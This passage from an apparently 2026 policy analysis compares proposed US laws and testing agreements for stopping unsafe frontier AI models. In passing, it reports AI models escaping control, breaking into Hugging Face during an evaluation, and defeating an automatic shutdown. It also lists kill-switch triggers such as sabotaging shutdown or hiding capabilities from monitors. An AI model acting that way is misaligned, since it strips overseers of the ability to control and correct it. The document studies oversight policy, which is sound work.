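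The experience with Mythos partly supports this worry. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview by April 2026. In May the Commission still had no access to Mythos after several meetings with Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Anthropic may have been more willing to share the model with a body that couldn't punish the company. But UK AISI also had more experience and a longer relationship with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much its lack of powers mattered. An EU agency did get Mythos 5 after the Commission's powers had begun.

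Separation can also make the findings more credible, because an enforcer that has publicly threatened a company might read an ambiguous result as proof that it was right. British aviation separates investigation from regulation for similar reasons. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch works out why an aircraft crashed and makes recommendations, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a similar division for AI, in which safety institutes and other independent testers examine models and regulators decide whether to authorise the risky ones.

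The best argument for combining testing and enforcement in one body is speed. An enforcer who wasn't involved in the testing has to learn what 22 steps out of 32 means, whether the safeguards were on and how much to trust the result, which could use up most of the ten days. A joint body can also order the tests its legal case will need. If a tester has no powers, a developer can ignore it or stop cooperating once the results become inconvenient. Consent can also end for other reasons, as it did when the White House intervened in September.

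The AI Office does both jobs, although it can hand the testing to outside experts. But putting both jobs in one organization doesn't guarantee coordination. CAISI and the export control bureau are both part of the Commerce Department, yet CAISI seems to have had little influence on the Fable decision.

Keeping the tester and the regulator separate, but requiring the tester to hand over certain findings, seems better than either extreme. The tester would share most findings only with the developer, including ordinary safeguard flaws that companies are happy to fix. If a result crossed a threshold published in advance, the tester would have to send it to the regulator, which would have to respond within, say, three days. Developers would be somewhat less candid about models near the threshold, but they would know beforehand which results could lead to an order. Britain would still need a new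 law, because it currently has no regulator with the power to act on such a finding.

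## What proposed US laws would add

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act, which is partly why the Commerce Department resorted to export controls in June. Four proposals from 2026 would give the government a power designed for unsafe models: two House bills, a draft by Senate negotiators, and a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. None appears to have become law by early December.

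### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July. Its five original cosponsors included the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours. Bigger developers would have further duties:

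- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an outside audit every year.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent evaluator that holds a federal licence.

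The proposed definition of an incident is wider than the states' definitions. The theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody got hurt, and so would losing control of a model. A dangerous capability that testers discover still wouldn't count.

Licensed evaluators would have access to a developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. They would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and Commerce could order any extra assessment it thought necessary. An evaluator who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But the Act treats a model's risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them, so evaluators would also have to weigh those benefits and might disagree about whether to refer the same model.

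The referral rule would close part of the accountability gap by requiring someone to pass on a bad result. But the rule would apply only to licensed evaluators of very large developers. The Act doesn't mention the government's own testing centre, so the official in the example could take a finding to the Secretary but wouldn't have to, and the Secretary wouldn't have to act on it.

### How an emergency order would work

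Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would also have to cause the harm by providing weapons help that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

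An order could be narrow. The Secretary could keep a model from the public but let vetted security teams use it, or allow the launch once a particular safeguard was in place.

The procedure has up to four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the risk is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
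2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. It stays in force in the meantime unless the judge decides otherwise.

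A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing quickly. If it asks on the first day, it gets a decision by day 30, and the provisional order lapses seven days later unless a final order has replaced it, so the provisional order lasts at most 37 days. If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the order lapses anyway, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

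Unlike Lutnick's June letter, an order under section 8 would have to describe the source of the risk, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and any fix that would be enough. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer therefore couldn't escape an order by adjusting the model and renaming it.

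### The price of defying an order

Anyone who breaks an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that defied a final order for its full 90 days could owe up to $900 million for a single continuing violation. If it broke two restrictions at once, such as by selling the model and also using it internally, the maximum might be $1.8 billion.

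A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $900 million in about six and a half days. It could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion under the EU's AI Act. A company that cared only about money might defy the order, because a model that brought in more than 7% of the company's daily revenue would earn more than the $10 million daily fine.

The Act's other sanctions are probably better deterrents. If the Attorney General shows that a developer has broken an order or is about to, the court must issue an injunction, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs others to, faces up to ten years in prison, which few executives would risk for three months of sales.

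### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce to petition a federal court to block a model, leaving the decision to a judge. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a trigger much like the FRONTIER Act's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

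Commerce might struggle to win in court. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that Commerce would need to build a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a judge would ask only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and lawful.

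The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce would surely raise that harm with the judge, but the one-sided wording could affect the outcome of a close case.

Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim, however, thinks the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

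Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained in detail why it prefers a court. In the Senate talks, it objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to block models and pushed for public disclosure of risks, according to Punchbowl reporting summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government. That seems right, but Anthropic's concern is still legitimate, because Commerce published no evidence when it forced the company's models offline in June, and a judge could have demanded some.

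After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems. It is unclear whether those proposals will change the court procedure.

### The Senate draft

In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the Senate draft would create a "duty of care", requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have. They had published no text when the talks became public, so outsiders know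 about the draft mainly from aides and lobbyists.

Senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This could shift some of the burden of proof to developers. An official with a bad test result could ask Commerce to make the developer justify the launch, rather than having to prove the danger with whatever access the developer had allowed.

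Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a dispute over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to test their models with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private evaluators, so compulsory government testing could be the Senate draft's most important addition.

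### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from producing answers and shut it down.

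Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no current law guarantees that companies can shut their AI systems down. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when one of its research models escaped in September.

The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

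- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It gets out of control, for instance by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. That exclusion is awkward because several of the worst incidents of 2026 began as tests. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the models left the controlled environment, but the wording is ambiguous.

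The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up's first model would therefore be exempt unless Homeland Security used its power to update the definitions.

An order would have no time limit. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A developer that defied an order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation.

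### The four proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Unsafe model; details unsettled | An incident that has already occurred outside testing |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Federal court, on Commerce's petition | The government; exact powers unsettled | Homeland Security Secretary |
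| Speed | Immediate if urgent | Depends on the court | Unsettled | Immediate after an incident |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Presumably up to the court | Unsettled | No limit |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court after a final order | Court decides first; presumably a higher court afterwards | Federal court | Reconsideration, federal appeals court, or both |
| State law | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks | Overrides state laws on certain risks | No general override |

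### One finding under each proposal

Suppose testers report that a model materially helps people make a biological weapon. The developer is "very large" and plans to launch in ten days. It disagrees with the finding, probably because it thinks the model only repeats what is in textbooks.

That argument matters under the FRONTIER Act, which excludes information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere. Pointing to a rival's chatbot is less likely to work, because the exclusion doesn't apply when the other source is a general-purpose AI model. The most useful evidence would therefore be an uplift study.

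The table assumes that a licensed or registered evaluator reaches the same conclusion on the day of the finding.

| | By day 3 | By day 10 | By day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The evaluator must refer the matter; the Secretary can already issue an order | A provisional order can stop the launch | A final order can be in force |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator must report the risk; Commerce can prepare a petition | The launch goes ahead unless a judge has blocked it | A judge may have ruled |
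| Senate draft | Commerce might ask the developer for proof of reasonable steps | The government might block the launch | The developer might be challenging the decision in court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can't issue an order | The launch goes ahead | Homeland Security can act only if an incident has occurred |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would probably have to hear the developer first, because ten days is enough time for a conversation. Suppose the Secretary gives notice on day 3 and issues a provisional order on day 7. On day 8 the developer asks for a hearing, and the decision comes on day 38, the last day allowed. The provisional order would then lapse on day 45, so the Secretary would need to issue a final order by then. The final order could keep the model off the market until day 135, or longer if renewed.

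Under Anthropic's draft, whether Commerce could stop a release in time would depend on how quickly it can write a petition and a judge can understand it. Federal judges can grant temporary orders within a day or two in emergencies, and one might do so here if the final law allowed it. But a judge who had to settle a dispute about virology without deferring to anyone might well want more than a week. If the developer published the weights on day 10, a ruling for Commerce on day 45 would achieve very little.

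The kill switch bill seems particularly unsuited to this finding. A model that helped a terrorist by following instructions wouldn't clearly be out of control, so Homeland Security might have to wait for at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage before acting.

### Whether "imminent" comes too late

Making a biological weapon can take months, so the developer could argue that no catastrophe is imminent on launch day and that the Secretary has no power to act until somebody is close to an attack.

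Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could reasonably argue that a planned release poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines the term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk has to be close, not the deaths it could cause. A launch in ten days would make the risk impending even if an attack was a year away. A court might still apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so it would help if Congress stated that a planned release can qualify.

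The Act is less effective against serious but less urgent problems. If an evaluator recommends better safeguards for a model that is six months from release, the developer must describe its response within 14 days, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Act doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendation. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the developer's own safety framework, which would have to meet minimum requirements set by Commerce. This would help only if the framework covered the problem.

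### What an exclusive power takes away

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors evidently want to give developers one clear procedure. But if the Commerce Secretary refused to act, the NSA or Homeland Security couldn't use other powers to restrict the model. The president could still press the Secretary to issue an order or appoint a new Secretary, though an appointment might take longer than ten days.

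The loss is smaller than it looks because the other powers are poorly suited to dealing with unsafe models. Export controls target foreigners, whereas section 8 would also cover American users and a company's own staff. Section 8 could also work as fast as the June letter, since the Secretary could skip the notice in an emergency.

Officials might also be able to avoid the restriction fairly easily. It applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for an action, so they could still limit a model on other grounds, such as keeping it from a foreign military. If they sent a letter as uninformative as June's, the developer would first have to establish their real reason.

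The clause seems broad enough to cover some informal requests, because it applies to any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model's release. If OpenAI had thought that imminent catastrophic risk prompted the June request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have asked a court to declare the request unlawful, though it would have had to be willing to sue the government.

The two House bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorise a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the kill switch bill doesn't. If Congress passed both as drafted, Homeland Security might be unable to shut down a runaway model in the most dangerous cases. Adding a reference to section 8 to the kill switch bill would fix this.

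Anthropic's draft would also bar other agencies from suspending a model and give Commerce a weaker power instead. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That seems right for a developer that refuses to cooperate, given how quickly the government got Fable 5 taken down.

### Who checks the Secretary

The June order made developers and their customers worry about how willing the government is to intervene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). A Secretary with the power to halt any frontier model could use it to punish a company for a political disagreement or to help a competitor.

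The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days, along with the preliminary basis for a provisional order or the full written finding for a final one. The public would see final orders, with redactions, but wouldn't automatically see provisional ones.

The protections are weakest at the start. The Secretary would issue the provisional order, choose the hearing officer and make the final determination. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A spiteful Secretary could keep a model off the market for 45 days, then let the order lapse without ever having to defend the evidence before a judge. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue lost 10% of its revenue during those 45 days, as in the earlier example, it would lose about $600 million.

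Anthropic proposes requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect, which protects the developer but could let a dangerous model launch while the judge reviews the evidence. A fast court review while the order stays in force would probably work better, and the kill switch bill already lets a developer go to court immediately.

### What states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A state might argue that this preemption doesn't cover a law already in force, because such a law isn't "new", but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

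The federal replacement would be stronger in several ways. A continuing failure to report could cost $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and could sue developers that broke the disclosure and evaluation rules. They could also still use general consumer protection or public nuisance laws, whereas Anthropic's draft might prevent them from using those laws to suspend a model over a catastrophic risk.

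However, the Act could leave a gap of months in which developers have no duty to report incidents to either the states or Commerce. It does not delay preemption, which would presumably begin as soon as the president signed the bill. Commerce would then have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rules took effect.

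Preemption would also last indefinitely. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have limited it to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A time limit would give Congress a reason to check whether the federal system was working and would let states act again if it wasn't.

Permanent preemption is easier to defend in the FRONTIER Act than in Anthropic's draft, because the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce update its requirements for safety frameworks and evaluators as models changed. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce couldn't set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress.

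Even the FRONTIER Act is less flexible about which models it covers. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though better training methods may make smaller models dangerous. States might be able to regulate those smaller models, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models.

### Where the proposals stand

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the kill switch bill appears to have had a floor vote since.

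The Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. No agreement appears to have emerged by early December, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

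President Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

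## Writing remedies into an agreement before testing starts

Congress may not pass any of these proposals soon, but even without a new statute, officials and developers could write into the testing agreement what will happen after a bad result. The best time to do this is before testing starts, when the developer doesn't yet know whether its model has a problem.

### Eight clauses

| Clause | What it fixes | What it costs the developer | How a developer could evade it |
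|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Arguments about whether a result is serious | It can't easily call a bad result tolerable | Submit a weaker version, or keep the test short |
| Fixed wait after a bad result | A launch before anyone can respond | Sales lost during the wait | Launch first as a "preview" |
| Graded response | A choice between blocking the model and doing nothing | Less say over the remedy | Give "restricted" access to thousands of customers |
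| Retesting of fixes | Repairs that no outsider has checked | Staff time, perhaps more delay | Block only the exact attack the testers used |
| Route for disputes | Deadlock | Outsiders may decide the launch date | Drag out the choice of panel |
| Notice to named agencies | Defenders who hear too late | A greater risk of leaks | Insist that the finding is still provisional |
| Right to publish a summary | Customers who never learn of the finding | Embarrassment, perhaps lost sales | Redact the important parts |
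| Notice before leaving | A developer that quits when the result arrives | Little, unless it wants to leave | Stay in but stop submitting models |

A threshold has to be specific enough that both sides would agree on whether a result meets it. For the model in the example, the threshold could be taking over the simulated company network without human help in at least two of ten attempts. The agreement would also have to specify the model version, the tools and the number of tokens it can use. The parties should probably review the thresholds every six months, because models improve quickly. They also need a way to deal with unforeseen dangers, perhaps by letting the testers start the waiting period if two separate teams consider a finding serious.

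The wait should start only when the testers deliver a written result showing that the model has crossed a threshold. If the wait lasts 14 days, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue that loses 10% of its sales over that period would give up about $190 million. That is a lot to give up voluntarily, so the testers should accept a deadline too. If they haven't delivered a result within, say, 21 days of getting the model, the developer can launch. Otherwise slow testers could hold up a launch without finding anything.

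The response should depend on the finding:

- If the safeguards fail, the developer repairs them before release.
- If the model has a dangerous skill but the safeguards hold, vetted defenders get it first.
- If it has a dangerous skill and the safeguards fail, nobody outside gets it until it passes a retest.
- If it attacks outsiders without being asked, the developer holds back the version that acts on its own.

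Testers may also be readier to report a moderate problem if doing so doesn't automatically block the launch.

Retesting matters because repairs that look finished often don't fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, after crashes involving updated cars, the US car safety regulator began investigating whether the update had worked. AI testers should repeat their original attack and then try variations the developer hasn't seen.

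To settle disputes, each side could name one expert, and those two could choose a third. The panel would rule within five days, and the developer would not release the model before then. An American agency can agree to binding arbitration under the Administrative Dispute Resolution Act, but only after it has issued guidance in consultation with the Attorney General. The testing centre would therefore need to prepare that guidance well before any dispute.

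A 90-day notice period for leaving would achieve little if the developer could stop submitting models. The agreement should therefore state which models it covers, such as any that beat the developer's previous best on agreed benchmarks. The wait should still apply to a model that testers have already received.

### The two-to-three-week window

Ball and Frazier propose two or three weeks of voluntary testing before a general launch, mainly to give defenders a head start. Developers often know what a model can do weeks or months before the organisations that must defend against it, and small businesses, nonprofits and local governments are least able to catch up. Ball and Frazier imagine a model with strong hacking skills being released days before an election. Even without proof of an attack, the losing side could blame the model, and election officials would find the claim hard to dismiss.

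CISA's response fund could help such organisations prepare, but Congress put only $100 million into it in 2021. That is about $1,100 for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, so CISA would have to choose whom to help.

The window also has to cover testing and the defenders' preparation. If the testers need 14 of the 21 days to reach a firm conclusion, defenders have one week to prepare, and many organisations take longer to install an ordinary update. If the wait instead started when the testers reached their result, defenders would have the same amount of time however long the testing took. Ball and Frazier's version is easier for a developer to accept, because the developer can plan the launch date from the start.

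An agreement could combine the two, with three weeks of testing for every major model and two more weeks only if the model crosses a threshold. The extra two weeks are important because, under Ball and Frazier's window, the developer doesn't have to fix or hold back anything.

### Terms that private evaluators have negotiated

In autumn 2026, developers began to let more outside evaluators work inside their companies. The terms of this access are a useful guide to what developers will accept.

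Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce's staff will get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce can publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

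However, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found something alarming in one, it could tell the committee but not the public. A government tester that accepted the same term couldn't publish results about most unreleased models.

Apollo Research had six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

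Governments should copy that last right. It costs the developer almost nothing when the redactions are reasonable, and readers can see when they aren't.

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. The critics seem right that OpenAI hasn't yet kept the promise, since Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

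Anthropic has gone further, at least in its announcements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's other main choice, a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, is more debatable. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

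AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, opposes using evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture and Anthropic have partnered since December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to large companies, which seems hard to reconcile with that condition.

Deep access costs fairly little compared with a delayed launch. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and Charnock and colleagues put the cost of the AI-assisted analysis at about $400,000. Even so, the investigators couldn't question the model involved.

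Independent auditors could also check whether the developer keeps its side of the agreement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors verify a company's safety claims and examine its practices as a whole, including security and decision-making. Of their four levels of assurance, they recommend the lowest for frontier AI generally and the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

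After a bad result, an auditor could confirm that the launched model was the one that passed the retest and that only vetted customers were using a restricted version. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. This would help because a model that passed in March may have new tools by May.

None of the terms Transluce and Apollo have described requires OpenAI to delay a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Officials should therefore borrow the access and publication terms from these contracts but add a waiting period of their own.

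### What could make the clauses bind

A developer could sign all eight clauses and still launch on day ten. Whether it would dare depends on what it would lose.

A contract requires clear terms, an exchange and an intention to be bound. The British memoranda are explicitly non-binding, so nobody could enforce them. In the United States, a 1986 law lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements with companies, which can be legally binding. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), a court found that the Air Force had breached such an agreement by disclosing a company's data. NIST could use the same type of agreement and offer testers' time or classified threat information in exchange for a company's promise to wait.

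A breach would be hard to remedy because courts usually award money, and the government would struggle to prove that an early launch had cost it anything. The two sides could set a sum in advance, but a court won't enforce one so large that it amounts to a penalty. The developer could instead agree to accept a court order against an early launch, which would help more, although a judge could still refuse to issue it.

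The closest AI case is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let the company restructure in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require measures up to halting a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback.

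That is encouraging, because it suggests a developer will respect a negotiated power to delay, at least when its own foundation's board holds that power. But the committee consists of part-time board members with no publicly known staff of their own for this work. The attorneys general also had leverage that a testing centre usually lacks, because OpenAI needed something from them.

**Government purchasing** could supply some of that leverage. Agencies can write requirements into their contracts under ordinary procurement law, and President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" is a precedent for language models. It told agencies to require compliance with set principles and to charge vendors for removing models that violated them. An agency could similarly buy only models that had passed any retest. A company that falsely certified compliance to get paid could owe triple damages under the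 False Claims Act.

The condition should apply only to the model the government is buying, because conditions on a contractor's wider business are harder to defend in court. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the president had probably exceeded his authority under federal purchasing law when he required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Since developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, a narrow condition might still achieve most of what officials want, though a developer with little government business could ignore it.

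**Insurance** policies could exclude damage from a model that the developer launched during the wait, and state insurance regulators could approve or reject such terms. In late 2025, several American insurers were instead asking regulators to let them exclude all AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

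No insurer appears to have publicly made the launch of a frontier model conditional on a government test. A rich developer could pay for its own losses, and no ordinary policy would cover a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Insurance is therefore more likely to influence smaller developers and the businesses that build on their models.

Deception law applies when a company misleads its customers. The FTC has brought cases over broken privacy promises since the late 1990s, and it has applied the same law to claims about AI. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

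For this to work, the developer must make its promise public, because a secret clause can't mislead customers. The promise must also be specific. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to see that problems get fixed. President Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company could claim to have followed such general terms after almost any launch. Breaking a published promise to wait 14 days after a failed test would be much harder to explain away.

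A company's first deception case usually ends with an order to stop, and heavy fines follow only if the company breaks that order. The developer could also withdraw its promise openly before launching. Customers would then at least know that something had changed, and a clause requiring 90 days' notice would make a hasty withdrawal harder.

### How product recalls work

American companies usually recall dangerous products voluntarily, but in many industries they do so knowing that a regulator could force them to. US law gives regulators different powers for different products.

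| Product | Can the regulator order a recall? | The usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Yes, for most food since 2011 | The company recalls the food, often after talks with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Drugs | Not for most drugs | The FDA asks, and can warn the public or go to court |
| Consumer goods | Yes, after a formal hearing | The company must report a serious hazard within 24 hours, then negotiates a recall |
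| Cars | Yes, after an investigation and a formal decision | The manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days and repair it free |

Before 2011 the FDA could order a recall of infant formula but not of most other food. The Food Safety Modernization Act let it order a recall if food was probably contaminated or mislabelled for allergens and could cause serious illness or death. The FDA must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If it then orders the company to stop distribution, the company can have a hearing within two days.

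The FDA has rarely used its power to order food recalls. By the end of 2018 it appears to have formally started the process three times and issued one order. In 2013 a maker of pet treats and a maker of dietary supplements recalled their products after receiving the formal notice. The order came in April 2018, after Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to recall salmonella-contaminated products made from kratom, a herbal stimulant. The FDA oversees hundreds of food recalls a year, so companies nearly always act without an order.

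Most companies already recalled contaminated food before the FDA gained the power to order recalls in 2011, because they feared lawsuits and losing customers, so the power probably matters most for the rare company that refuses. It also hasn't made recalls prompt. In a 2017 audit of 30 food recalls, the health department's inspector general found that they began an average of 57 days after the FDA had learned of the hazard.

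Regulators that cannot quickly compel a company to act often rely on publicity. In April 2021, after the death of a child, the Consumer Product Safety Commission publicly warned families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Peloton called the warning misleading but agreed to a recall 18 days later. It later paid a $19 million penalty, mainly for reporting the hazard too late. A testing centre with the right to publish a summary would have some of the same influence, but without the threat of a penalty.

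Legally forcing a company to act can be very slow. The same commission began a case against Amazon in July 2021 over products such as faulty carbon monoxide detectors, and took three years to decide that Amazon was responsible for recalling them. A regulator with the power to order an AI model withdrawn would need a much faster procedure, like the provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act.

### Where the comparison fails

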